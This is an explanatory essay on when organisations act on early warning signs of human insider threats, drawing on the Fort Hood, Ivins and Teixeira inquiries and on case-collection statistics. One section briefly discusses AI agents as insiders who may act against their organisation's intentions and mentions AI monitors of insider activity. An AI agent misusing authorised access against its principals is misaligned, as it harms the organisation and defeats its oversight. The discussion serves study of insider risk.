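# Acting on Early Behavioural Warning Signs of Insider Threats

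## Insiders, warning signs and the decision to act

An insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information, sites or staff. Employees, contractors, cleaners with a badge and visiting lift engineers are all insiders. Nearly all of them use their access for their work, but a few misuse it. Inquiries often find that a colleague or manager had seen something odd weeks or years earlier. Organisations therefore have to decide, long before any crime is certain, how worried a colleague should be before speaking up and how worried the organisation should be before it acts.

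Until May 2023 NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, used "insider" only for people who exploit their legitimate access or intend to. It then widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access, because the old wording failed to separate the workforce as a whole from the few people in it who become a threat. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses much the same wide definition. Counting everyone with access as an insider makes it possible to ask what share of insiders will ever do serious harm. The lower that share, known as the base rate, the less any single odd act should worry anyone. Good figures for the base rate are scarce. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026*, the yearly assessment by the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), gives nothing more exact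 than "very few employees".

The harm itself takes several forms, and real cases show how far apart they lie:

- **Theft.** David Yen Lee accepted a job with a Chinese competitor in February 2009 and resigned from his old one in March. He had spent several months downloading trade secrets worth between $7 million and $20 million, according to the FBI's *The Insider Threat*, a brochure for managers.
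- **Espionage.** The same brochure has the case of Greg Chung, an engineer who spied for China from 1979 to 2006 and stole hundreds of thousands of documents.
- **Sabotage.** Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe an insider at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant who in 1982, before the plant had started up, detonated explosives on the head of a reactor's pressure vessel.
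- **Leaks.** Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks an enormous store of classified material in 2010.
- **Violence.** Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in October 1984.

Insiders also do harm by accident, such as by losing a memory stick or falling for a fraudulent email. How often this happens is unclear. *Secure your team*, an NZSIS guide for employers, says insider acts are more often unintentional than deliberate. But in Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program*, Patrick Reidy, then the FBI's security chief, put accidents at just under a quarter of the incidents tracked each year. Deliberate misuse is harder to act on early because the person may be hiding it.

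### Why walls and passwords are not enough

Fences, login pages and gate guards keep out people who lack permission to enter, but insiders have permission. Reidy describes them as "authorized users doing authorized things for malicious purposes", and adds that in more than twenty years of espionage cases none of the spies had needed hacking tools or extra privileges. Gandhi's protection failed in this way. After death threats in 1984 her security staff brought in more personnel, but the officer in charge later said that the whole reorganisation had been designed to stop an attack from outside. After the army's assault on the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. She refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing one community from her house. Her refusal was reasonable in that nearly every guard the proposal would have moved was presumably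 harmless.

Adding guards can make the problem worse, because guards are insiders too. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Vetting before hiring also has limits. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Once an organisation has let someone in, it can judge the risk only by how that person behaves.

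### What counts as a warning sign

A warning sign is observable behaviour that is evidence, but not proof, that an insider will cause harm. It is easily confused with three related things.

Debt is a risk factor, but it is a circumstance rather than an act. It may make theft somewhat more likely across a large workforce, but it does little to predict what one indebted person will do this month. The FBI brochure lists "personal factors" such as debt, divorce and a pending layoff separately from "behavioral indicators" such as needless copying, although it includes being "overwhelmed by life crises" among the behaviours. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), draw a similar line between what people bring with them or suffer and what they do at work. They class rule-breaking as a predisposition if it happened before someone joined and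 as a concerning behaviour if it happens on the job.

A rule violation may or may not be a warning sign. Someone who emails a sensitive file to a private account to finish a task at home has knowingly broken a rule and, in NZSIS's terms, is negligent without meaning any harm. An employee can also show a warning sign, such as asking for access he does not need, without breaking a rule. The difference matters because a warning sign always involves a prediction about what the person will do next, while an organisation can deal with a violation under its ordinary disciplinary rules without making one.

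An organisation that waits for proof, such as stolen files on a competitor's server or a recorded payment, instead of acting on warning signs will usually act only after the harm is done.

Specialists in violence define warning signs more strictly. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012), in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment*, reserve the term "warning behaviors" for acute changes in conduct that are evidence of growing risk and "require an operational response". Most of what colleagues notice in an office falls well short of that standard. In its brochure, the FBI lists enthusiasm for overtime and logging in while on holiday, but concedes that many people do some or all of the things on the list and that most of them will never commit a crime.

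### An invented case

Suppose a systems administrator at a payroll company is passed over for promotion and quarrels with his manager in front of the team. Three weeks later, he asks the IT service desk for access to the database of customers' bank details. His work does not require it, but he mentions a server move that might. The next month, he copies several thousand files between one and three in the morning on two nights.

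The manager and half a dozen colleagues saw the quarrel, but the access request went to a clerk who has never met the man. The files were copied while everyone was asleep, so only a monitor can detect the copying. A monitor is software, often an AI model, that reviews an insider's activity and raises alerts. If the company doesn't log file copying, it will have no record of the most telling of the three events. People can also hide their troubles. NZSIS describes a government employee whose judgement slipped after a change in private life. The employee told neither peers nor managers, for fear of looking bad, and later misused privileged access to another agency's system. That case is hard to reconcile with the claim in NZSIS's own guide that insider threats "never emerge without some kind of early warning".

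Anyone who notices a warning sign has to decide whether to report it. A manager may think a quarrel is only a quarrel, or worry that a report will look like revenge. A clerk may be too busy with a queue. Shaw and Sellers found that coworkers hold back because they fear wrecking a career, fear retribution, or sense that management likes the person. Even blunt statements can go unreported. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told some fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. His remarks drew wide attention only after he was arrested in Yemen in 2010 on allegations of involvement with al-Qaeda.

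Even if all three warning signs are reported, the reports may go to different places: the quarrel to human resources, the access request to a ticket system, and the alert to a security analyst who has forty others that morning. None of the three would trouble a sensible person much alone, but together they might, if somebody sees all of them. In January 2026, CISA published guidance on setting up a multidisciplinary team to manage insider threats, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. Involving more than one office does not guarantee that anyone follows up on a warning sign. Bunn and Sagan recount that before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas, two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed that the other was watching the gunman's messages, and neither was.

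Someone must then have the authority to decide what to do. The head of security may want the administrator out of the building, the lawyer may fear a claim for unfair dismissal, and the IT director may need him for the server move. If no one can choose between them, the easy course is to do nothing or to transfer him to another department, where his new manager won't know his history. Bunn and Sagan judge that almost every organisation passes on troublesome employees in this way, on a smaller scale.

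**Acting.** A graded response to the administrator might start with a conversation, then move to refusing the database access, cutting back the access he has, and finally suspending him. The right step depends on timing. NZSIS recommends timely support from a line manager, which can turn someone aside before anything happens. The FBI warns employers not to let a suspected spy know of the suspicion, and to call in experts. A friendly talk carries little risk in the week after the quarrel, but after the second night of copying it could prompt a thief to destroy the evidence, so the FBI's advice fits better then. The clerk could have refused the database request without suspecting him at all, because his job did not require the access.

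This story could end in two ways. In one, he sells the files, and an investigator describes the quarrel, the request and the copying as an obvious progression. In the other, the server move was real, he copied the files at night because the system is quiet then, and he has forgotten the quarrel. The company's records on the morning after the second night are the same in both cases, and any rule for acting early has to work from those records.

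### Two thresholds, two errors

The reporting threshold is the level of concern at which someone who sees a warning sign should pass it on. An action threshold is the level at which the organisation should take a given step, so a graded response has several, from a low one for a conversation to a high one for suspension. People with different knowledge apply the two kinds of threshold. The clerk sees one request and cannot know about the quarrel, so he has to judge whether someone with a fuller view would want to hear about the request. The person who decides what to do has, or ought to have, all three reports, can ask the administrator's department about the server move, and is accountable for the result.

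The threshold for reporting a concern should therefore normally be well below the threshold for any severe step. A clerk who asks himself "is this enough to get a man suspended?" before reporting will say no every time, and nobody will be able to put together reports that would have made sense in combination. The company can also discourage reporting by suspending people after a single report. Staff then learn that reporting someone gets them punished, and keep quiet until they are nearly certain. A low reporting threshold is tolerable only where a report by itself does little to the person it concerns.

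A company can get the decision wrong by acting against a harmless administrator or by failing to act against a harmful one. The first error begins with a false alarm, a report or alert about an insider who was not going to cause harm, and may ruin a loyal employee's career. According to NZSIS, overreacting can also push a person further towards an insider act, as can underreacting. False alarms also wear down the people who have to read them. In 2012 three protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and set off several detectors. A new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking. The protesters were outsiders, but an analyst facing forty alerts about colleagues is in much the same position as the guards.

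Failing to act on a real threat can lead to an inquiry and press coverage. Acting against a harmless employee is an error that mostly stays in a personnel file, and a success can look just like it. If a talk with his manager persuades an administrator to drop a plan to steal, nobody will ever know that there was a plan. Organisations therefore learn more about the threats they miss than about the people they wrongly suspect. Decision theory has a formula for setting the threshold for each action, based on how much harm each error does.

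### AI agents, and what the evidence can bear

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as code, files and networks to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Some researchers now count such agents as insiders because they have authorised access and can act against their organisation's intentions. However, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing rules refer only to "a person". Official guidance has been slow to follow. CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide covers the use of AI to deceive staff but not AI's wider part in insider incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

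No single kind of evidence shows when to act. An inquiry into one attack can establish who knew what and when, but investigators work backwards from the attack and have no reason to look for people who behaved the same way and did no harm. Collections of cases show how often signs came before harm, and the critical pathway model, which traces a route from personal vulnerability through stress to a hostile act, draws on them. But these collections also leave out people who showed the signs and did no harm. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), for example, work from more than 3,000 publicly disclosed incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, which excludes both thieves who were never caught and harmless administrators.

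Surveys and interviews record what staff say they would report, which may differ from what they do when the case involves someone they work beside. Experiments can come closer to showing what people actually do, but the setting is artificial. Decision theory can be used to calculate the threshold for acting, but someone must first supply the probabilities and judge how bad each outcome would be. Staff who run existing programmes can count reports and interventions, but they rarely learn what would have happened if they had left a person alone. A paper from PNNL, an American national laboratory, sums up the difficulty as "no ground truth, innumerable variables, and sparse data". AI agents can be easier to study than human insiders, because their actions can leave detailed logs and researchers can run the same situation many times. But Pistillo and colleagues caution that an agent's behaviour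 in a controlled test may not carry over to real use. Such tests are even weaker evidence of how a human administrator with a grievance would behave.

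## Inquiries into attacks that followed warnings

People who investigate an attack already know the outcome, and so does every witness they interview. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins investigated the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, for the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In their report, *A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011), they acknowledged that hindsight can hide how ambiguous the facts looked and how much else officials had to deal with. They tried to judge officials only on the information those officials had and considered at the time.

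After an attack, it is hard to establish how a warning sign looked beforehand. *A Ticking Time Bomb*, the 2011 Senate report on the Fort Hood shooting, takes its title from two officers' description of the gunman, but its notes trace the phrase to interviews that a Pentagon review conducted after the shooting. It's unclear whether either officer had put it so strongly before. A memo or complaint written before an attack is much better evidence of how a sign looked at the time than a witness's later description.

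### Nidal Hasan's superiors

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, carried two pistols into the building at Fort Hood where soldiers prepared for deployment. He killed thirteen people and wounded dozens more. He had spent most of the previous six years training in the Washington area, first as a resident at Walter Reed Army Medical Center and from 2007 as a fellow at the military's medical university.

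People around Hasan noticed early that he was in difficulty. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, a classmate heard him question whether he could fight other Muslims, and in the third year of his residency a supervisor suggested that he leave the Army. They explored whether he qualified as a conscientious objector. When that did not work out, the supervisor again urged him to resign, but Hasan stayed. Encouraging an officer who seemed to be in the wrong job to leave was a humane first step that took little effort, but no stronger step followed when it failed.

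The signs became more explicit in 2007, in the last month of Hasan's residency, when he had to give a talk on a psychiatric subject. His draft consisted almost entirely of references to the Koran, contained no medical terms, and suggested that revenge might be a defence for the attacks of 11 September 2001. His superiors told him to revise it if he wanted to graduate. The director of the residency programme doubted that he was fit to graduate, but Hasan improved the talk somewhat and passed, partly because nobody had set a standard for such talks.

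In August 2007, less than a month into the fellowship, he gave a presentation on whether the war on terror was a war on Islam. His classmates, all military officers, protested so loudly that the instructor stopped him after two minutes. Several said that he justified suicide bombing. He also told classmates that his religion took precedence over the Constitution he had sworn to defend, and some reported him to superiors. By mid-2008 he had written three times that Muslim soldiers might kill their fellow soldiers.

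His superiors did not discipline him, refer him to counterintelligence or try to discharge him. They gave investigators several reasons:

- One thought Hasan devout rather than extreme, and said he would have accepted similar remarks from a follower of another religion.
- Some cited academic freedom. A senior official at Walter Reed found the 2007 talk thoughtful and even-handed, and even the doubting programme director felt that Hasan could help others understand Muslim culture.
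- Officers who chose the fellows said he was the only Army applicant. The fellowship's director feared losing the programme if the place went unfilled.
- Some favoured sending him to Fort Hood because a large base would have other psychiatrists to monitor his work and report on it.

There is only limited evidence that fear of seeming to discriminate kept Hasan's superiors from acting, though retellings of the case often give it as a reason. One officer who had reported Hasan believed that worry about discrimination complaints stopped others from challenging Hasan, and the committee shared this concern, but none of the superiors gave it as their own reason. Bunn and Sagan say more firmly that at least some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look discriminatory. People seldom admit to such a motive, so the superiors' silence doesn't rule it out.

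Hasan also performed poorly at work. Both programme directors ranked him in the bottom quarter. He had been on probation, and he sometimes missed work or was unavailable when he was the doctor on call. His official evaluation for the year to June 2008 nevertheless placed him among the better fellows and credited his work on Islam with "extraordinary potential to inform national policy and military strategy". The next gave him passing marks on all seven Army values and all fifteen leadership attributes, and the only criticism in either evaluation concerned a fitness test.

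Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of American national security agencies, puts more weight on the Army's routines than on individual mistakes. In a panel discussion published as the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's *Insider Threats* (2017), she said the evaluation form was a set of yes-or-no boxes for deciding promotions. It had no room for a warning sign unless the writer wanted to deny the officer promotion. Commanders kept a second, franker set of files on their own staff, but these stayed with the unit and were discarded when the officer moved on, so a new commander would see only the praise.

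Few officers had any reason to write a worse evaluation. The Army was fighting two wars with only 83 percent of the medical officers it needed, and mental health specialists were especially scarce. One military official told Zegart that people would have thought you were stupid if you suggested someone should not get promoted. Bunn and Sagan add that removing an officer on security grounds was slow and cumbersome, and that soldiers used the phrase "packaged for export" for a poor performer who was written up well enough to be moved elsewhere.

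In July 2009 Hasan moved to Fort Hood. The officer who assigned him there told a counterpart at the base, "you're getting our worst". That remark casts some doubt on the claim that his superiors chose Fort Hood because people there could monitor him, although they may have wanted him supervised and also wanted someone else to do it. The officer gave the warning orally, and Hasan's written evaluations contradicted it. Three months later the Army told him that he would deploy to Afghanistan.

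### Hasan's messages and the two task forces

By then the FBI had known of Hasan for most of a year. In December 2008 he had written to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical American cleric in Yemen, to ask whether a Muslim soldier who killed fellow soldiers would be a martyr. A second message, on 1 January, expressed sympathy for the Iranian government. The FBI intercepted both messages. The Webster Commission, led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, later investigated how the FBI handled them.

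The messages went to the Joint Terrorism Task Force in San Diego, which was investigating Aulaqi. These task forces are led by the FBI and include officers on loan from other departments. The agent in charge saw a possible threat and learned that an Army officer named Nidal Malik Hasan worked at Walter Reed. On 7 January 2009, he asked the Washington task force to look into the officer. He marked the request as routine and let Washington decide what action to take, if any, as he had done with earlier requests about people who wrote to Aulaqi.

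An officer in San Diego misread "Comm Officer" in Hasan's military record as "communications officer", when it meant "commissioned officer". The agent then worried that Hasan might be able to read intelligence reports and learn about the Aulaqi investigation, so he decided not to send one out. Such a report could have told senior defence officials that one of their officers was writing to Aulaqi.

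A supervisor in Washington took nearly fifty days to assign the request, perhaps because the office was busy with threats around President Obama's inauguration. The investigator who received it was on loan from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which mostly handles waste, fraud and abuse. He first read it on 27 May, ninety days after it was assigned and the day his work was due, and finished in four hours.

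In those four hours he established that Hasan was a doctor with a recently renewed Secret clearance, and read about 65 pages of personnel records, including the glowing evaluations. He concluded that the messages to Aulaqi were part of Hasan's research, which the Army seemed to encourage. Hasan's use of his own name also reassured him. Zegart thinks a fraud investigator would reason this way, because criminals usually cover their tracks. He was looking for evidence of a crime and concluded that Hasan was not committing one.

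The investigator considered interviewing Hasan or his superiors but decided against it. He and his supervisor thought an interview might expose the Aulaqi investigation. They also believed that the Army would have to tell Hasan's commanders, that this would damage his career, and that FBI rules requiring the least intrusive method therefore ruled out an interview. The Webster Commission rejected both reasons. It pointed out that agents routinely talk to people under a pretext, and that one could have asked Hasan for his views on radicalisation or invited him to give a lecture. The investigator had in effect set the same high action threshold for a conversation as for a severe sanction.

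The investigator could not access the local files that recorded Hasan's probation and poor attendance, but he could have learned of them by asking. Hasan was still at Walter Reed in May 2009, among people who had observed him for years.

The San Diego office found Washington's reply "slim". The agent there thought the praise in Hasan's personnel file was unhelpful, since such files typically contain praise. He had challenged another office's response to one of his requests only once before in his career. This time he asked a defence colleague to write to the Washington investigator, because he did not want to be "the heavy". In an email on 12 June, the colleague complained that nobody had interviewed Hasan or contacted his command, and asked whether Hasan was secretly a source for the Washington office. Washington replied that he was not, to its knowledge, and offered to look again if San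 Diego had more information or wanted specific action. The colleague remembers a later phone call in which the investigator said that Washington did not interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites. The investigator does not remember the call, and the FBI has no record showing whether it took place. Nobody took the dispute to FBI headquarters.

The San Diego office had more information, but no one there realised it. Between January and June Hasan sent Aulaqi fourteen more messages and received two replies. He offered money, asked for help finding a wife and, on 31 May, relayed a speaker's argument for suicide bombing, commenting that the logic seemed to make sense to him. An agent and an analyst in San Diego read all the messages but did not connect them to the January request. The FBI's database could not link new messages to old ones automatically, the agent relied mainly on memory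 and notes, and the analyst had never added Hasan to the spreadsheet he used for this purpose. The San Diego office assumed that the Washington office would check the database for further messages. The Washington investigator did not know the database existed and expected San Diego to send him anything new.

The two reviewers had gone through more than 20,000 documents in the Aulaqi investigation by mid-June, and more than 29,000 by the day of the attack, or 70 to 75 every working day. Under that load, failing to recognise a name from five months earlier was an ordinary mistake, even though the message of 31 May is alarming to read now. But the San Diego agent picked out Hasan's first message at once, wrote down why it worried him and later objected when Washington did so little. He did all this before the attack, so hindsight cannot explain his concern.

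Even so, Hasan's two messages to that point contained no threat. The Webster Commission accepted that Washington's conclusion might have been reasonable if those messages and the central personnel file had been all there was to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* cites a later report that found no evidence that Aulaqi directed Hasan, contrary to some press accounts.

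### Bruce Ivins and what his clinicians knew

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made seventeen others ill. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines there for many years. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. Some of his colleagues never accepted the department's conclusion, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

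The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, read Ivins's sealed psychiatric records with a federal court's permission and published its report in 2011. The people who knew of the warning signs were mostly outside his laboratory. Ivins had told clinicians about a long obsession with a college sorority, and in 2000 he told a counsellor of a plan to poison a young woman. His colleagues knew him as an eccentric but productive scientist. The panel judged that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have learned of it from his medical records if it had pursued them.

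Unlike Hasan's fellow officers in the classroom, a counsellor who hears about a poisoning plan has a professional duty of confidence. She may also not know that the patient handles anthrax, or whom to call at his workplace. The laboratory knew that he had access to anthrax but not what he had said. Giving employers wider access to medical records could close this gap, but scientists who know that their employer will read the notes might stop seeing a psychiatrist, and then no one would learn of the warning signs.

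Hindsight is a particular problem here because the panel looked for warning signs in the records of a man whom the government had already named as the attacker. The records show missed warnings if Ivins was guilty, but if he was innocent, they show that a man can have an alarming history, a grievance and access to anthrax for decades without attacking anyone with it. Investigators can easily suspect the wrong person. The FBI had earlier pursued Steven Hatfill, who had also worked at the laboratory, for years before the Justice Department exonerated him.

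### Jack Teixeira's supervisors

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance because the systems held secret material, but his work gave him no reason to read that material. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified documents with friends on Discord, a chat platform. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a fifteen-year sentence.

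The Air Force Inspector General published his findings on Teixeira in December 2023. In September 2022 a member of his unit saw him taking notes from classified material and apparently putting them in his pocket. Supervisors spoke to him, but nobody checked what happened to the notes. In October supervisors told him to stop his deep dives into intelligence after he asked unusually specific questions at an intelligence briefing. At the end of January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing material that had nothing to do with his job.

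Some of his supervisors knew of only one of these incidents. A smaller group knew most of the story and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, in part because they feared the officials would overreact. The Inspector General concluded that if any of them had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and stopped the leaks several months earlier. A report is unlikely to have prevented the leaks entirely, since he had begun sharing secrets before anyone saw him take the notes.

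Teixeira's first incident might not have set him apart from a harmless airman. The wing had encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work, and a curious young man's questions about the war in Ukraine were in keeping with that. By January, however, he had gone back to the classified material after an explicit order to stop. His supervisors had recorded this in their own memoranda, and they could have acted on his disobedience without guessing whether he was a leaker.

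Sharif Mobley's co-workers had even less evidence to act on. He carried supplies and did maintenance at five nuclear plants, where he had unescorted access, though not to the vital areas. His fellow union members apparently did not report his talk of holy war, and Bunn and Sagan cite this as a caution to nuclear managers who assume they would catch someone like Hasan. They describe no harm to any of the plants. His co-workers may have taken the remark for a bad joke, as such remarks often are, but the reporting rule did not require them to decide whether he meant it.

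### Why people who knew did not act

Bunn and Sagan say such failures happen because employees can get into trouble for reporting a colleague and security rules can keep offices from seeing each other's information, so even glaring signs can go unheeded. They think organisations with carefully selected staff are especially exposed. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories encourage pride in their staff's loyalty, and their managers can come to believe that insider attacks happen only elsewhere.

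The explanation fits Hasan's case well, since Bunn and Sagan built much of it from that case, but it fits the others less evenly. Starting a process was a burden at Walter Reed, where removing an officer took months of work and would have left the Army short of a psychiatrist. Teixeira's supervisors had a much easier option, which was to tell the security office, but the prospect of a harsh response held them back. The two problems call for different remedies, because a simpler removal procedure might have helped at Walter Reed but could have made supervisors in Teixeira's unit even more reluctant to speak.

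A cumbersome discharge procedure protects difficult but harmless officers from superiors who dislike them, and most officers whom a superior would like to remove are presumably harmless. This is easy to overlook after an attack, when it seems absurd that paperwork was an obstacle. Such a procedure is defensible if milder measures are available. In Hasan's case, Army policy allowed his commanders to discipline him without discharging him. The Senate Homeland Security Committee found that they had ample authority but no training in telling extremism from ordinary religious practice.

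Of these cases, only Hasan's clearly shows supervisors passing on someone they had concerns about. Ivins stayed at the same laboratory, and Teixeira's supervisors kept him in the unit. No one has shown that Hasan planned to attack Fort Hood when the Army chose to send him there, so the killings there don't establish that the transfer was the decisive mistake. A struggling doctor may well do better at a larger hospital with more supervision. The transfer would have been no worse than many others if the people at Walter Reed had written down what they told their counterparts in private. Not doing so was a mistake regardless of what Hasan did later, because patients at Fort Hood had an interest in knowing that their psychiatrist sometimes did not answer his phone.

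**Split information** is the cause that recurs most consistently. In Hasan's case, some people knew about the presentations and others about the messages. Ivins's clinicians knew what he was thinking, and the laboratory knew what he had access to. Some of Teixeira's supervisors knew of one incident and others of several. An investigator who already knows the culprit's name can quickly gather these facts and see how well they fit together, but before an attack nobody knows which name to search for. Pooling everything about everyone would also produce many troubling combinations among harmless people, and the number of reports needed to justify a step has to be calculated. The FBI's failure was narrower and easier to condemn, because Washington already had Hasan's name and an open inquiry into him, and one search under that name would have turned up the later messages.

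**Trust in vetted staff.** Hasan, Ivins and Teixeira had all passed background checks. Bunn and Sagan warn against the halo effect, in which people assume that a colleague they like is also trustworthy, and note that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow. The halo effect does not explain Hasan's case, since few of his superiors seem to have liked him. The Washington investigator instead misplaced trust in documents, taking a renewed clearance, a promotion and a run of praise as evidence that Hasan was safe.

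The officer's favourable evaluations were very weak evidence that he was safe. If the Army praised nearly every officer, as Zegart argues, then a dangerous officer would have had a glowing file too. The agent in San Diego knew this before the attack. Investigators should scrutinise reassuring signs as closely as alarming ones, and ask how often a harmful insider would show them too.

The Webster Commission put much of the blame on **unclear ownership**. In practice, the FBI office that received a request was responsible for it, but this was not written policy, and each task force acted as though Hasan was the other's responsibility. San Diego was investigating Aulaqi and treated the people who wrote to him as a secondary concern, while Washington saw Hasan as part of San Diego's case. Both also deferred to the officers on loan from the Defense Department, so two men who had never met and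 did not work for the FBI ended up settling a dispute between two FBI offices. This criticism depends less on hindsight than any other. Even if Hasan had been harmless, a request about a possible threat to soldiers should not have sat unread for ninety days, and a written objection should not have been left unresolved. An organisation can find this kind of fault before an attack by checking how long its requests wait and who closes them.

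### The harmless people who showed the same signs

A sign's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the sign is among harmful insiders as among everyone else. Some signs, such as Hasan's poor performance, can add little. Even if every future attacker ranked in the bottom quarter of their group, knowing that someone ranked there would only about quadruple the estimated probability that they would attack, which would still be very small.

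His religious views were a less reliable warning sign. Thousands of Muslims were serving in the American military, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee described violent Islamist extremism among them as extremely rare. Unease about fighting in a Muslim country was presumably common, and one superior called it understandable. Religion was a poor warning sign outside the military too. The Webster Commission cites an FBI count of 318 terrorist events in the United States between 1980 and 2005, of which the FBI attributed 7 percent to Islamic extremists. If the Army had reported officers for devotion, it would have raised many false alarms and given Muslim soldiers good reason to distrust it.

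Defending suicide bombing to a room of fellow officers is much rarer, and asking a radical cleric about soldiers who kill their comrades is surely rarer still. The best evidence is how people reacted before the attack. The class stopped a lecture, officers complained to superiors, and an FBI agent in another city asked for an inquiry. These people met soldiers or read suspicious messages every day, and they found Hasan's conduct unusual. But their reactions do not show how rare it was. Investigators interviewed only people who had known Hasan. Nobody searched the records of other military doctors to count those who had voiced similar views, or checked what became of everyone else whose messages to Aulaqi had prompted a routine request.

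A mild step, such as a conversation with Hasan's commander, would have been justified even if 99 in 100 officers who behaved as he did were harmless, provided that it did little damage to those 99. The proportion who are harmless matters much more for discharge, though conduct unbecoming an officer may justify discharge without any prediction of violence. The committee relied partly on Hasan's unfitness as an officer when it said that he should have left the Army. Because that argument doesn't depend on predicting violence, it is stronger than the committee's suggestion that the signs foretold a massacre.

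It is also hard to say what acting would have achieved. Lieberman said the massacre "should have been prevented", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators criticize FBI and Pentagon in Ft. Hood shooting case* (2011). He and Collins were more careful in the report they signed, arguing that a thorough inquiry would have made the FBI much more likely to connect Hasan's messages with his behaviour at work, and that he would then have lost his clearance and, the senators hoped, his commission. Several steps had to succeed in turn. If, purely for illustration, there were three and each had a 70 percent chance of success given the one before, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 34 percent. A discharged Hasan could also still have bought a pistol, as he did from a shop near Fort Hood in July 2009, though he would have found it harder to reach a room full of soldiers.

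A thorough and persistent investigation can also target the wrong person. The FBI suspected the CIA officer Brian Kelley of being a spy who turned out to be its own agent, Robert Hanssen. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong, which is sensible for a guide to mistakes. But the incentives that kept Hasan's superiors quiet presumably also kept officers quiet in hundreds of units where nobody attacked anyone. Doing nothing about an odd colleague usually turned out to be right in those units, and no committee examined those decisions.

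## Collections of cases: how often warning signs came first

An inquiry into a single attack can establish that Nidal Hasan's classmates complained about him, but it can't show whether colleagues usually have reason to complain about an attacker beforehand. To find out, researchers collect many cases, ask the same questions about each one and count the answers. Writers on insider threats often quote the findings that 97 percent of saboteurs had come to the attention of supervisors or co-workers and that 92 percent of attacks followed a negative event at work. Both figures come from the same set of 49 attacks and are weaker evidence than they seem.

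### Forty-nine saboteurs

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) describes 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders sabotaged computer systems in sectors such as telecommunications, banking and government. Researchers from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, found the cases in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's own fraud investigations. For each case, they read investigative and court records, interviewed investigators and company staff, and answered several hundred questions about it, working backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They interviewed only one of the insiders.

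One was a system administrator at a defence manufacturer, angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the company's production software onto a single server and intimidated a co-worker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing colleagues, a program he had planted deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

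Keeney and colleagues report that 80 percent of the saboteurs had drawn someone's attention beforehand by behaving in a worrying or inappropriate way. People at work were among those who noticed in 97 percent of those cases, which works out to about 78 percent of all the saboteurs, or roughly 38 of the 49.

The popular version comes from a later CERT report, *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008), which said that 97 percent of its insiders had come to the attention of supervisors or co-workers. The report covered only 30 of the 49 cases, so the figure represents 29 people. Moore and colleagues chose those 30 because the files held enough information to trace how each case developed. That choice probably raised the figure, because someone who quarrels with everyone leaves a thicker file than someone nobody noticed.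 If both teams judged behaviour in the same way, only about nine of the 19 saboteurs left out had drawn attention at work. Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can generalise from such comparisons with any confidence.

The meaning of the 92 percent figure changed in a similar way. Keeney and colleagues wrote that "a specific event or a series of events" triggered the attack in 92 percent of cases, and that these events included work-related ones "among others". They named three work-related kinds: losing the job (47 percent), a dispute with an employer (20 percent) and a demotion or transfer (13 percent). Those cover at most 80 percent of cases, and the paper doesn't say how many of the other triggering events were related to work. Moore and colleagues reported that 92 percent of insiders attacked after a negative work-related event, when the earlier figures supported only "most".

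A third figure, that 78 percent of unauthorised disclosures follow a stressful event at work, has no clear origin. The closest match is in Shaw and Sellers, who say that 78 percent of insiders had at least one negative event at work before they first communicated with a foreign government, and 92 percent before they handed over information. They cite an unpublished manuscript from 2010 and don't say how many insiders it covered. Because the 78 percent figure is about spies contacting a foreign government, it can't support a claim about leaks in general. Negative events in the manuscript also included poor reviews, stressful surroundings and trouble with colleagues, and most people who stay in a job for ten years will have had at least one of those.

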